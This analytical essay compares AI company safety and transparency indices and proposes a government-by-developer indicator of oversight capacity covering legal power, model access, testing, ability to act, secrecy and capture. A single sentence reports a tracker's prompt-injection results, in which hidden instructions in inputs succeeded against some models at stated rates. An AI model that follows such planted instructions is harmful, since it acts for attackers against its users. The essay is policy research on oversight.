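Readers may trust a ranking more if a second index produces a similar one. Eight companies appear in both the 2025 transparency index and the summer 2026 AI Safety Index, treating Google and Google DeepMind as one company and Alibaba and Alibaba Cloud as another. Spearman's rank correlation measures how closely two rankings match. It is 1 if they are identical, about 0 if they are unrelated, and −1 if one is the reverse of the other.

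The calculation ranks only the eight companies on each index, then squares the difference D between each company's two ranks.

| Company | Transparency score | Rank | Safety score | Rank | D | D² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 46 | 1 | 2.66 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Google | 41 | 2 | 2.01 | 3 | −1 | 1 |
| OpenAI | 35 | 3 | 2.28 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| DeepSeek | 32 | 4 | 0.47 | 7 | −3 | 9 |
| Meta | 31 | 5 | 1.32 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
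| Alibaba | 26 | 6 | 0.87 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Mistral | 18 | 7 | 0.33 | 8 | −1 | 1 |
| xAI | 14 | 8 | 0.65 | 6 | 2 | 4 |

The squared differences add up to 18. With n = 8 companies:

ρ = 1 − 6ΣD² / (n(n² − 1)) = 1 − (6 × 18) / (8 × 63) = 1 − 108/504 ≈ 0.79

This is a high correlation, and unrelated rankings would match this well only 1–2% of the time. But eight companies are too few for a precise estimate, and a rough 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.2 to 0.96. Even that interval assumes the companies are a random sample, when the makers of both indices picked them for their prominence. A change of one or two points in a score can also change the correlation. If DeepSeek had scored 30 for transparency instead of 32, it would have swapped places with Meta, and the correlation would be 0.86.

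The two indices agree mostly on which companies lead. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI are the top three in both. Among the other five companies, the correlation is only 0.2, so the two indices together provide little evidence on whether, for example, xAI is better or worse than Mistral.

The largest disagreement is over DeepSeek. The company publishes its model's weights, earned three quarters of the transparency points for basic information about the model, and ranked third of 13 companies on disclosing computing power. The AI Safety Index gives much more weight to plans and tests for severe risks, and its panel failed DeepSeek on risk assessment, safety frameworks, existential safety and governance. Both judgements can be right, because a company can be open about how it built a model without publishing a plan for controlling it.

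The trackers also differ in timing. Stanford's team scored Llama 4 for Meta and o3 for OpenAI, whereas the Future of Life Institute's files cover Muse Spark and GPT-5.5. But editions closer in time don't agree better. The institute published its winter scores a week before the transparency index came out, and the correlation between the two is 0.71 across the seven companies they share, compared with 0.75 for the summer edition and the same companies.

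Both indices rely mainly on what companies make public, so a company with a large policy staff can raise its marks in both. The four highest safety scores in the table belong to the four companies that answered the institute's survey. Two indices can therefore agree because they both miss the same undisclosed information. If OpenAI ended its cooperation with CAISI without changing any public document, a recalculation from those documents would still give 0.79.

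### Shared sources

Some of the trackers also borrow from one another. The AI Safety Index takes the structure of its Safety Frameworks domain, and the evidence for it, from SaferAI. Its indicator on technical safety research uses AI Lab Watch's list of companies' publications, with later work and missing companies added. Two of its nine Current Harms indicators are benchmarks from the Stanford centre that houses the transparency index, but it does not use the transparency scores.

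If reviewers weighted all indicators within a domain equally, the four framework indicators would make up 1/6 of the AI Safety Index's overall score, the research indicator 1/24, and the two benchmarks 1/27. About a quarter of the score would then depend at least partly on work by the makers of other trackers.

The institute left all the scoring to its own reviewers, so their grades are a second opinion on the quality of the frameworks, but not the result of a second search for evidence. If SaferAI's researchers had overlooked a clause about notifying a government, the reviewers might never have seen it either. Five companies have both a SaferAI total and a Safety Frameworks grade, and the two rankings differ only in that Google DeepMind and Meta swap places. The correlation between the rankings is 0.9, but they are not independent findings because they rely on much of the same evidence.

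Borrowing can also carry old information into a new edition. The institute avoided this with AI Lab Watch by adding research published after the site's last update, which it could do because research papers are public. Nobody outside the company and state laboratory involved could update an old entry on confidential testing in the same way.

### What each tracker does well

Stanford's index is the best of these sources on what companies disclose about data, computing power and the use of their models. The AI Safety Index has the best public evidence on which state laboratories tested a model. SaferAI's detailed marks help officials and others who need to know what a company has promised in writing. Stelling and colleagues suggest that regulators could use such assessments to judge whether frameworks meet legal requirements and where further rules are needed. Only the legislative trackers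 show which duties exist in law. AI Lab Watch preserves a dated record of companies' practices up to 2025.

The Frontier Hazard Tracker, a newer project run by the AI safety start-up Gray Swan, doesn't use company documents. It tests how models behave as autonomous agents on 17 benchmarks, so a company can't improve its results by answering emails. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that attackers who hid instructions in a model's input succeeded within 15 attempts 2.3% of the time against Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 94.3% of the time against an open Nvidia model. Gray Swan developed some new benchmarks with Nvidia, but says it funds its public evaluations independently and controls the findings. The results can show a government how a model behaves, but not whether any government saw that model before release.

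Indices can also push companies to disclose more. When Stanford's index launched in 2023, Stanford HAI quoted Rishi Bommasani, one of the researchers, as hoping the comparison would motivate companies to improve. The 2024 edition is the best evidence that it did. Wan and colleagues report that every company assessed in both years published new information, and that some set up internal processes for doing so. For AI21 Labs, Aleph Alpha and Writer, new disclosures accounted for roughly half their points.

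The pressure seems to work better on low-ranked companies than on high-ranked ones. Of the six companies scored in all three editions, Meta and OpenAI fell from the top two places to the bottom two, while AI21 Labs rose from fifth to first. Changes in the indicators may partly explain these shifts.

The AI Safety Index has a mixed record too. Its winter survey revealed details that had not been public, but leading companies weakened their pause pledges while the institute was grading them. Assessments can also put pressure on companies because, as Stelling and colleagues describe, competitors find it harder to call a commitment impractical once one company has made it. For example, OpenAI has no written rule on notifying authorities, and a critic can now point to Anthropic's.

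Pressure of this kind could increase government access even where the scores can't measure it. For example, if OpenAI adopted a rule on notifying authorities, officials could learn things they might not otherwise hear. An index can also influence the law. Wan and colleagues say policymakers drew on the 2023 edition for the EU AI Act's transparency requirements and for the Foundation Model Transparency Act, a bill in the US Congress. This is the team's own account, and the index was probably one source among many.

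## What an indicator of government oversight capacity would measure

Researchers in other fields have scored governments for years. The Right to Information Rating compares countries' freedom of information laws, and the Global Health Security Index compares their preparedness for epidemics. Other researchers have since checked both against what happened in practice, and their findings are useful to anyone designing a similar measure for AI.

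### Strong laws and weak practice

Two advocacy groups, Access Info Europe and the Centre for Law and Democracy, launched the Right to Information Rating in 2011 to score countries' right to information laws. RTI Rating's *Methodology* describes 61 indicators in seven categories, including exceptions, appeals and sanctions. Most indicators are worth up to two points, and the maximum total is 150. Researchers score each law, local experts review the result, and the rating adds new countries as they pass laws. Scores range from below 50 to above 130, according to RTI Rating.

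The rating covers only the legal framework. By its own account, some countries with weak laws are very open, and strong laws can't ensure openness if officials don't apply them properly. The Council on Foreign Relations compared the rating with the World Justice Project's Rule of Law Index, which covers practice, and found that Liberia, El Salvador and Sierra Leone had excellent laws but were below average at providing information.

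RTI Evaluation's *Comprehensive Methodology* is a separate tool for assessing how well a law works. Its users examine how central bodies handle appeals and what each public authority has done to apply the law. A country can have thousands of these authorities, so this takes far more work than reading a statute. Assessing oversight of frontier AI takes less work, because each government has only a few relevant authorities and a few companies to oversee.

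An AI indicator should score legal power separately from the information that officials receive. A single score for "reporting" would let a well-drafted statute make up for officials receiving no reports.

### The country that ranked first before COVID-19

The Global Health Security Index came out in October 2019, a few months before the COVID-19 pandemic. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security and the Economist Intelligence Unit scored 195 countries on 34 indicators in six categories, including detection, rapid response and the health system. The United States ranked first with 83.5 out of 100, and Britain ranked second with 77.9. The average was about 40.

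*The Global Health Security Index is not predictive of coronavirus pandemic responses* (Abbey, Khalifa and colleagues, 2020) compared 36 wealthy countries' scores on the index with their results up to 15 May 2020. It ranked each country on cases, deaths, tests and recoveries, and averaged the four ranks. The United States came 32nd, Britain came 35th, and the Netherlands, third in the index, came last. New Zealand, which had tied for 35th place in the index, came first. The rank correlation between preparedness and performance was −0.41, so countries that scored higher on preparedness tended to do worse.

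The data were poor. New Zealand's recovery rate was an impossible 124%, while Britain's was 0.45%, presumably because it hardly reported recoveries. But leaving out recoveries would not fix the index, because the Netherlands, Britain and Sweden would still rank in the bottom three.

Later studies disagree with one another:

- COVID-19 National Preparedness Collaborators (2022), in *Pandemic Preparedness and COVID-19*, studied 177 countries up to September 2021. They found no meaningful association between preparedness indices and infection or fatality rates. Trust in government, trust between people and low corruption had stronger links with low infection rates.
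- Goldschmidt (2022), in *The Global Health Security Index*, looked at Britain and the major EU countries. Early in the pandemic, higher scores went with higher death rates (a correlation of 0.52). The link had vanished by the end of 2020, and by July 2021 it had reversed (−0.55).
- Ledesma, Isaac and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of the Global Health Security Index as a predictor of COVID-19*, used excess deaths, which include deaths that nobody attributed to the virus, and adjusted them for age. Over two years, countries with higher scores had lower mortality. Some of these researchers work for NTI, which co-produced the index.

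The choice of outcome explains part of the disagreement. Countries with good surveillance count more of their COVID-19 deaths, so they can look worse than countries that miss more of theirs. *Pandemic preparedness improves national-level SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality data completeness* found that each 10% increase on the index was associated with reported death rates about 3% higher after 300 days. After adjusting for missing data, death rates were 7% lower, and after also adjusting for age, they were 10% lower. None of these three results is clearly different from zero.

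Validating an AI indicator against incident counts would have the same problem, because a government that receives and verifies reports will record more incidents than one that receives none. A better check would be how long officials took to learn of an incident, or whether they had tested a model before its launch.

The index's defenders also argue that it was never meant to predict outcomes. Stoto, Nelson and Kraemer (2023), in *Does it matter that standard preparedness indices did not predict COVID-19 outcomes?*, say such measures exist to find gaps in capacities that are necessary but not sufficient for a good response. Governments can hold one another to account for missing laboratories, but not for bad political leadership. This is a fair defence of the detailed scores but a weaker defence of the ranking, because a reader who sees a country in first place will expect it to cope well.

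The detailed scores contained warnings that averaging hid. The GHS Index's *The U.S. and COVID-19* points out that the United States had scored zero for public confidence in government and ranked 175th for access to healthcare.

The scores omitted other failures altogether. The GHS Index website later described "assets that existed on paper". The United States had a national stockpile of protective equipment but had not sufficiently replenished it after the 2009 flu pandemic. It had excellent laboratories, but federal rules stopped them from using their own tests until 29 February 2020. An AI testing laboratory could fail in the same ways if it had skilled staff but no model to test, or a signed agreement that nobody had used for a year.

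### Published proposals for AI

The closest published proposal is the World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), which assesses how ready 24 countries are to govern frontier AI. Researchers in Beijing wrote it under a programme co-led by Zeng Yi, a reviewer for the AI Safety Index. They used public sources to answer factual yes-or-no questions and, based on the answers, placed each country in one of five tiers, from S down to D, on 22 indicators.

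A country's tier depends on which conditions it meets, not how many. To reach tier A for incident reporting, a country needs an official reporting channel, a legal duty to report and published evidence since 2024 that officials have dealt with a specific incident. A country with the first two but no such evidence gets a B. Six of the 24 countries reached A or S on this indicator and five did for controlling how companies deploy AI, compared with 16 for setting and updating standards. The researchers publish no overall scores or rankings, which avoids the main problem with the health index.

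However, the assessment has two gaps as a measure of government access. First, some of its indicators cover a whole country, including its companies. A country can reach tier A for safety testing if domestic institutions publish tests of specific models and of whole systems, and the listed sources for this include company model cards. A country could apparently get an A because its companies publish their tests, even if its government does no testing. Second, the researchers answer "no" when they find no evidence of an arrangement, although they warn that one may still exist. A confidential testing programme would therefore lower a country's tier as much as having no programme.

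Other proposals cover parts of the problem:

- *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026) scores national policies on whether they provide an oversight body with money, expertise and ways to share information with other agencies. It scores what the policy says, so a promised budget can earn marks before anyone has paid it.
- Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, rates six arrangements, including the EU AI Act and UK AISI, on six requirements from political theory. His test of accountability has three parts: whether the overseer can observe conduct, demand a justification and impose consequences. He did all 36 ratings himself and calls for other raters to repeat them.
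- *The Foreign Policy AI Evaluation Gap* (2026) applies six capacities that Reuel and colleagues identified in 2025, among them assessment, access, verification and security.
- *The Chancellor Trap* (2026) uses the United Nations' scores for e-government as a stand-in for state capacity. These scores exist for many countries and years, but a country can have excellent online tax forms and no access to an unreleased model.

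These proposals rate countries, policies or institutions. Access to frontier AI also varies by company, since a laboratory may test one developer's models but never get access to another's.

### An illustrative design

An indicator could capture this variation by scoring each pair of a government and a developer. The design below is an untested illustration, and its example scores are invented.

Each pair gets a score from 0 to 4 on each of five dimensions, one for each link in the chain of oversight capacity. The table describes scores of 0, 2 and 4, and scores of 1 and 3 fall between those descriptions.

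| Dimension | 0 | 2 | 4 | Observable source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal power | No power to require information | The developer must file certain reports | Officials can demand any relevant document and the model itself | Statutes, regulations and court rulings |
| Information received | Nothing beyond what the public can read | Some reports arrive, but late or incomplete | Full reports arrive on time, and officials have checked a sample | The agency's count of filings, with due dates and dates of receipt |
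| Model access | None before release | Testers can query a version without safeguards | Testers can examine the model's internals and train it further, for at least 20 working days | Testing agreements, model cards and laboratory reports |
| Analytic capacity | No technical staff | Staff can judge a company's tests | Staff can run their own tests on every major model before release | Budgets, staff numbers, vacancies and published evaluations |
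| Ability to act | Officials can only give advice | They can fine a developer after a violation | They can halt a model quickly and have done so or rehearsed it | Orders, fines, court records and reports on exercises |

The scale for model access is adapted from *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026). The paper distinguishes black-box access (sending queries and reading replies), grey-box access (seeing some internal signals) and white-box access (full use of the internals, including further training). It treats information about the model and time for testing as separate matters. The score should include testing time because UK AISI and the private evaluator Apollo each had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

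The definitions need to be set in advance because experts classify the same kind of access differently. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) puts models without trained refusals in a separate "outside-the-box" category, together with training data and source code, whereas Charnock and colleagues discuss such models under black-box access. On the illustrative scale, the deepest outside access that OpenAI reported for GPT-5.5 would score a 2, and no company in the summer AI Safety Index reported access that would score a 4.

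The score in the table covers testing before release, so a note beside it should describe what investigators could access after an incident. According to *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), a regulator who arrives after an incident typically has only black-box access, and anything deeper requires the cooperation of whoever holds the model.

Vacancies may be a better measure of analytic capacity than budgets. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that fixed pay scales and slow hiring make it hard for governments to recruit the experts they need. A government laboratory can therefore have money it cannot spend on staff.

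Scoring five governments and nine developers on five dimensions produces 225 scores, five for each of the 45 pairs, but requires only about 105 judgements. A government's legal power, analytic capacity and ability to act are usually the same for every developer, so those three dimensions need 15 judgements. Information received and model access need a separate judgement for each pair, which adds 90.

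### Recording what the access rests on

The scores describe what a government can do today. Durability, meaning how easily that could end, needs a separate record. Each score would carry one of three labels:

- "Statute" means that ending the access takes a change in the law or a court ruling.
- "Contract" means that it rests on a signed agreement, and the entry gives the expiry date and says who can cancel.
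- "Goodwill" means that the company can stop whenever it likes.

Suppose a government scores 1 for legal power, 3 for information received, 4 for model access, 2 for analytic capacity and 1 for ability to act. It gets its information through an AI company's goodwill and its model access under a contract with that company. Seven of its 11 points then depend on the company's continued cooperation. Another government with the same scores, all based on statute, would be in a much safer position.

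The labels shouldn't be converted into points, because durability doesn't measure how much access a government has, and the labels have no fixed order of durability. A five-year contract may outlast a statute that the next legislature repeals, and California's SB 53 lets a state office replace the reporting rules without a new law. The labels mainly help researchers know where to look for the next loss of access, whether in a legislature's calendar, a contract's expiry date or a company's next model card.

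### Two ways to average the scores

To put the five scores on a scale from 0 to 1, divide each by four. The invented government then has 0.25, 0.75, 1, 0.5 and 0.25. The arithmetic mean adds the scores and divides by five:

(0.25 + 0.75 + 1 + 0.5 + 0.25) / 5 = 0.55

The geometric mean multiplies them and takes the fifth root:

(0.25 × 0.75 × 1 × 0.5 × 0.25)^(1/5) ≈ 0.47

Suppose the legislature repeals the government's only reporting law, so that legal power falls from 1 to 0. A year later, the testing agreement also lapses.

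| Situation | Scores | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 1, 3, 4, 2, 1 | 0.55 | 0.47 |
| After the repeal | 0, 3, 4, 2, 1 | 0.50 | 0 |
| After the agreement lapses too | 0, 3, 0, 2, 1 | 0.30 | 0 |

The repeal barely changes the arithmetic mean, because high scores elsewhere make up for it. This is how the United States could score zero for public confidence and still lead the health index. Such compensation makes little sense if oversight needs every part to work. For example, a laboratory with perfect access learns nothing if it has nobody to analyse the results.

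The geometric mean falls to zero if any link scores zero, which suits a chain whose links have no substitutes. The change from 0.47 to 0 would also be hard to miss, which makes the score useful as a warning.

But developers' voluntary agreement can substitute for legal power. CAISI has tested unreleased models because developers agreed to it, though it has no power to demand them. If its legal power scored 0, its geometric mean would also be 0, the same as that of a government that had never seen an unreleased model. Once one score is 0, the geometric mean also stays at 0 whatever happens to the others. In the table, the government loses all its model access in the second year and its geometric mean doesn't change, so a tracker that used only that number would miss the larger of the two losses.

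Publishing both means would help, but publishing the five separate scores would be better, because they show what each government should do next. Suppose another invented government scores 4, 2, 1, 2 and 2. Its arithmetic mean is also 0.55, and its geometric mean is 0.50. It has strong laws but weak access to models, so it should start using its powers. The first government has strong access but weak laws, so it should put its access into law before a contract expires.

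Journalists and ministers like rankings and may ignore an index that offers only a profile. The World Internet Conference's researchers accepted that risk. A compromise would be to print the five scores with their labels and headline the lowest score and the most recent loss, as in "legal power fell from 1 to 0 in March".

### When the access is secret

Governments often keep the details of model testing confidential. In these cases, the indicator should publish the range of scores consistent with the available evidence. Recording a zero would penalise a working programme, and guessing would give readers an unsupported figure.

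Suppose the invented government confirms that it has tested an unreleased model but won't say how deeply. Its model access then lies between 1 and 4. With the other scores unchanged:

lowest arithmetic mean = (1 + 3 + 1 + 2 + 1) / 20 = 0.40

highest arithmetic mean = (1 + 3 + 4 + 2 + 1) / 20 = 0.55

The tracker would report a range of 0.40 to 0.55, and 0.36 to 0.47 for the geometric mean. It should not report the midpoint as a best estimate, because nothing suggests that the middle of the range is more likely than either end. If another government's range overlaps with this one, the ranges don't show which government has better oversight.

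The range makes it possible to score access that is kept secret, but not to notice when that access changes. If testers lost their access without an announcement, the tracker would still show 0.40 to 0.55. The authority could address this by confirming each quarter that it still had access. If it didn't, the lower limit for model access would drop to 0 and the overall range would widen to between 0.35 and 0.55. The confirmation need not reveal anything sensitive. Without naming the models, NIST has already published the number of evaluations that CAISI completed.

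If officials object that publishing even this much would help an adversary or show companies where oversight is weakest, an auditor or parliamentary committee with security clearance could inspect the evidence and publish only the score. Delaying publication of the details by a few months would also protect a test in progress.

None of this works if the government refuses to take part, because outsiders could not tell a secret programme that was working well from one that had stopped. Each further secret dimension also widens the range and makes it less useful. If the score for information received were also known only to lie between 1 and 4, the arithmetic mean could be anywhere from 0.30 to 0.60. The width of the range would show how much the public can know, but not whether oversight had failed.

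### Updates and alerts

Researchers should update an entry in such a tracker as soon as an event justifies it, and should also check every entry once a quarter. Event-based updates quickly record losses of capacity that leave a public record, while the quarterly review is meant to catch losses that nobody announces. If researchers publish each review two weeks after closing it, a detectable but unannounced loss would go unreported for about 60 days on average (91/2 + 14) and 105 days at most. The average for the AI Safety Index, based on the gap between its last two editions, is about 143 days.

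Four kinds of event would trigger an alert without waiting for the review:

| Alert | Possible trigger | Where to look |
|---|---|---|
| Repeal or weakening of a law | A bill to repeal, delay or override a reporting duty passes one chamber, or a court blocks the duty | Legislative records, official gazettes and court dockets |
| Lapsed agreement | An agreement is 90 days from expiry with no announced renewal | The expiry dates in the tracker's own entries |
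| Loss of staff | A laboratory loses a fifth of its technical staff in a quarter, or its leader's post stays empty for 90 days | Budget documents, staff directories and answers to legislators |
| Late notification | A developer reports an incident after the legal deadline, or more than 15 days after discovery where no deadline exists | Agency statements, company reports and official inquiries |

The thresholds are as arbitrary as the scores. They are useful mainly because the indicator's makers would set them in advance, so nobody could decide that losing a fifth of the staff in a quarter was normal after it had happened.

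An alert shouldn't change a score automatically. A bill that has passed only one chamber has not yet removed any power, and a laboratory that loses five junior staff may also gain a better director. The alert means that a researcher is checking the entry, and a second notice gives the result. When a notification is late, the tracker should publish the dates. In Australia's Medicare case, the dates let readers separate the time before OpenAI discovered the access from the time it took to report it.

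Some of the facts needed for the indicator may not be public. *Who Can Change Course?* (2026), a review of how societies keep control over AI, finds that access to inspection and the effectiveness of remedies are unevenly documented across jurisdictions. For the indicator's early editions, researchers would probably spend more time requesting records than scoring them.

### Gaming, false precision and capture

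Once governments care about a score, some will try to raise it with little effort. A ministry could sponsor a law with sweeping powers that it never intends to use, or sign a testing agreement and send one junior official. The simplest defence is to score whether governments use their powers and agreements, as well as whether they have them. For indicators of implementation, the World Internet Conference's researchers require records of enforcement, incident response or exercises, and they state that adopting a rule is not the same as implementing it.

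Scoring countries on their use of enforcement powers creates a different incentive, because it can encourage unnecessary punishment. To reach the top tier for laws and policies, a country must have issued a penalty, ban or other decision about a specific AI product. A regulator might never need to do so if all its companies comply, and one concerned about its image might fine a company just to improve its tier. Counting rehearsals as evidence reduces the pressure to punish. It doesn't help officials detect when a company sends them thousands of accurate pages but leaves out the important one. The filing would look complete, and only an inspection or a whistleblower could reveal the omission.

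A score of 0.55 is less precise than it looks. With five dimensions each scored from 0 to 4, the arithmetic mean can take only 21 values, and one point on one dimension moves it by 0.05. Stanford's two scorers disagreed on about a tenth of their yes-or-no marks. If two scorers differed by a point on two of the five dimensions, their results could be 0.10 apart, twice the effect of the repeal in the worked example.

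The calculation also assumes that moving from 0 to 1 on legal power matters as much as moving from 3 to 4 on model access. No data support this. Researchers could score each pair independently, publish their rate of agreement and print the profile in whole numbers. These steps would show readers how uncertain the judgements are, but not which link matters most. Learning that would take many cases of oversight working and failing, and frontier AI has produced only a few.

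An agency is captured when it comes to serve the interests of the companies it oversees, or of politicians who favour them. Capture is a serious problem for this design because a captured agency could score well on every dimension. Companies may even prefer to give a friendly agency full access. Barnett lists the influence of AI companies among the ways governments could lose the option to restrain AI, though he considers it reversible.

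A tracker can record some warning signs:

- who appoints and can dismiss the agency's head
- whether companies pay for any of its work
- how many senior staff arrive from developers or leave for them
- whether the agency can publish a finding without a minister's or company's consent
- what happened after it found a serious fault.

The last item is the most useful, because an agency that finds faults when no release ever changes has a problem even if it is formally independent. But an agency that finds no faults could be captured, incompetent or dealing with a careful developer, and the public record would look the same. A different laboratory could catch gross failures by repeating a random sample of the agency's tests, but no indicator built from documents can rule out capture.

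### Public disclosure and state access as rival checks

Some critics would object to measuring state access at all. They think public disclosure is the better check on AI companies, because a government can abuse what it learns.

A state laboratory could abuse its access to an unfiltered model by using it to help its own intelligence services break into computers. Charnock and colleagues note a similar danger on a smaller scale, that a malicious evaluator could use a model without refusals to help with a cyberattack. Officials could also pass one company's secrets to a favoured competitor, or threaten to suspend the models of a company whose owners criticise the government. Because much of the access is confidential, the victims might never find out.

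Public disclosure spreads knowledge more widely. Journalists, academics, competitors and foreign governments can check a published claim, and they can criticise a regulator that ignores it. The public also keeps the information when a new government takes office. A country without a testing laboratory gains as much from a good model card as a country with one. These are strong reasons to prefer publication for training data, labour practices, usage policies and most test results.

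These reasons are weaker where publication is dangerous or impossible. A company can't safely publish the prompts that make its model explain how to build a biological weapon, or release a version without safeguards. The public also can't test a model that exists only inside a company. Published documents are the company's own account, so somebody has to be able to check them against the model. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) accepts that greater regulatory capacity brings risks of abuse, but considers that capacity probably fundamental to any regime that can keep up with a fast-changing technology.

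Private evaluators can partly reduce the public's reliance on state power, since they can examine a model without controlling a police force or an army. But *Frontier AI Auditing* notes that their access depends on the developer's discretion. Without legal protection, they can lose it for reporting something unwelcome. A legislature could guarantee their access. The public would then rely on state power again, but officials would have less direct control of the model.

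Governments can also limit the risk by managing access carefully. Charnock and colleagues describe safeguards from other industries, such as temporary accounts, duties divided among staff, and logs of who opened which file. They propose these to protect companies' secrets, but a court or an independent auditor could also use the logs to check whether officials had misused a model.

A tracker could therefore report, beside the five scores, a sixth entry on whether anyone can check the authority. The wording could come from Rost's test of "non-domination", which is whether the people affected by a decision can challenge, review and override it in practice. The entry should stay out of the average. Otherwise a government could offset weak courts in the average by gaining deeper access to models, which would make the danger worse.

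None of these replies is enough for a state without independent courts or a free press. Logs don't restrain a government that controls the auditor, and a profile of five 4s might describe a country where AI companies operate as part of the security services. A democracy can also move in that direction while keeping every power it acquired for safety reasons. A higher score is therefore not always better. The five scores measure what a government could find out and do about advanced AI, and whether it should have that much power depends on who can stop it from misusing that power.
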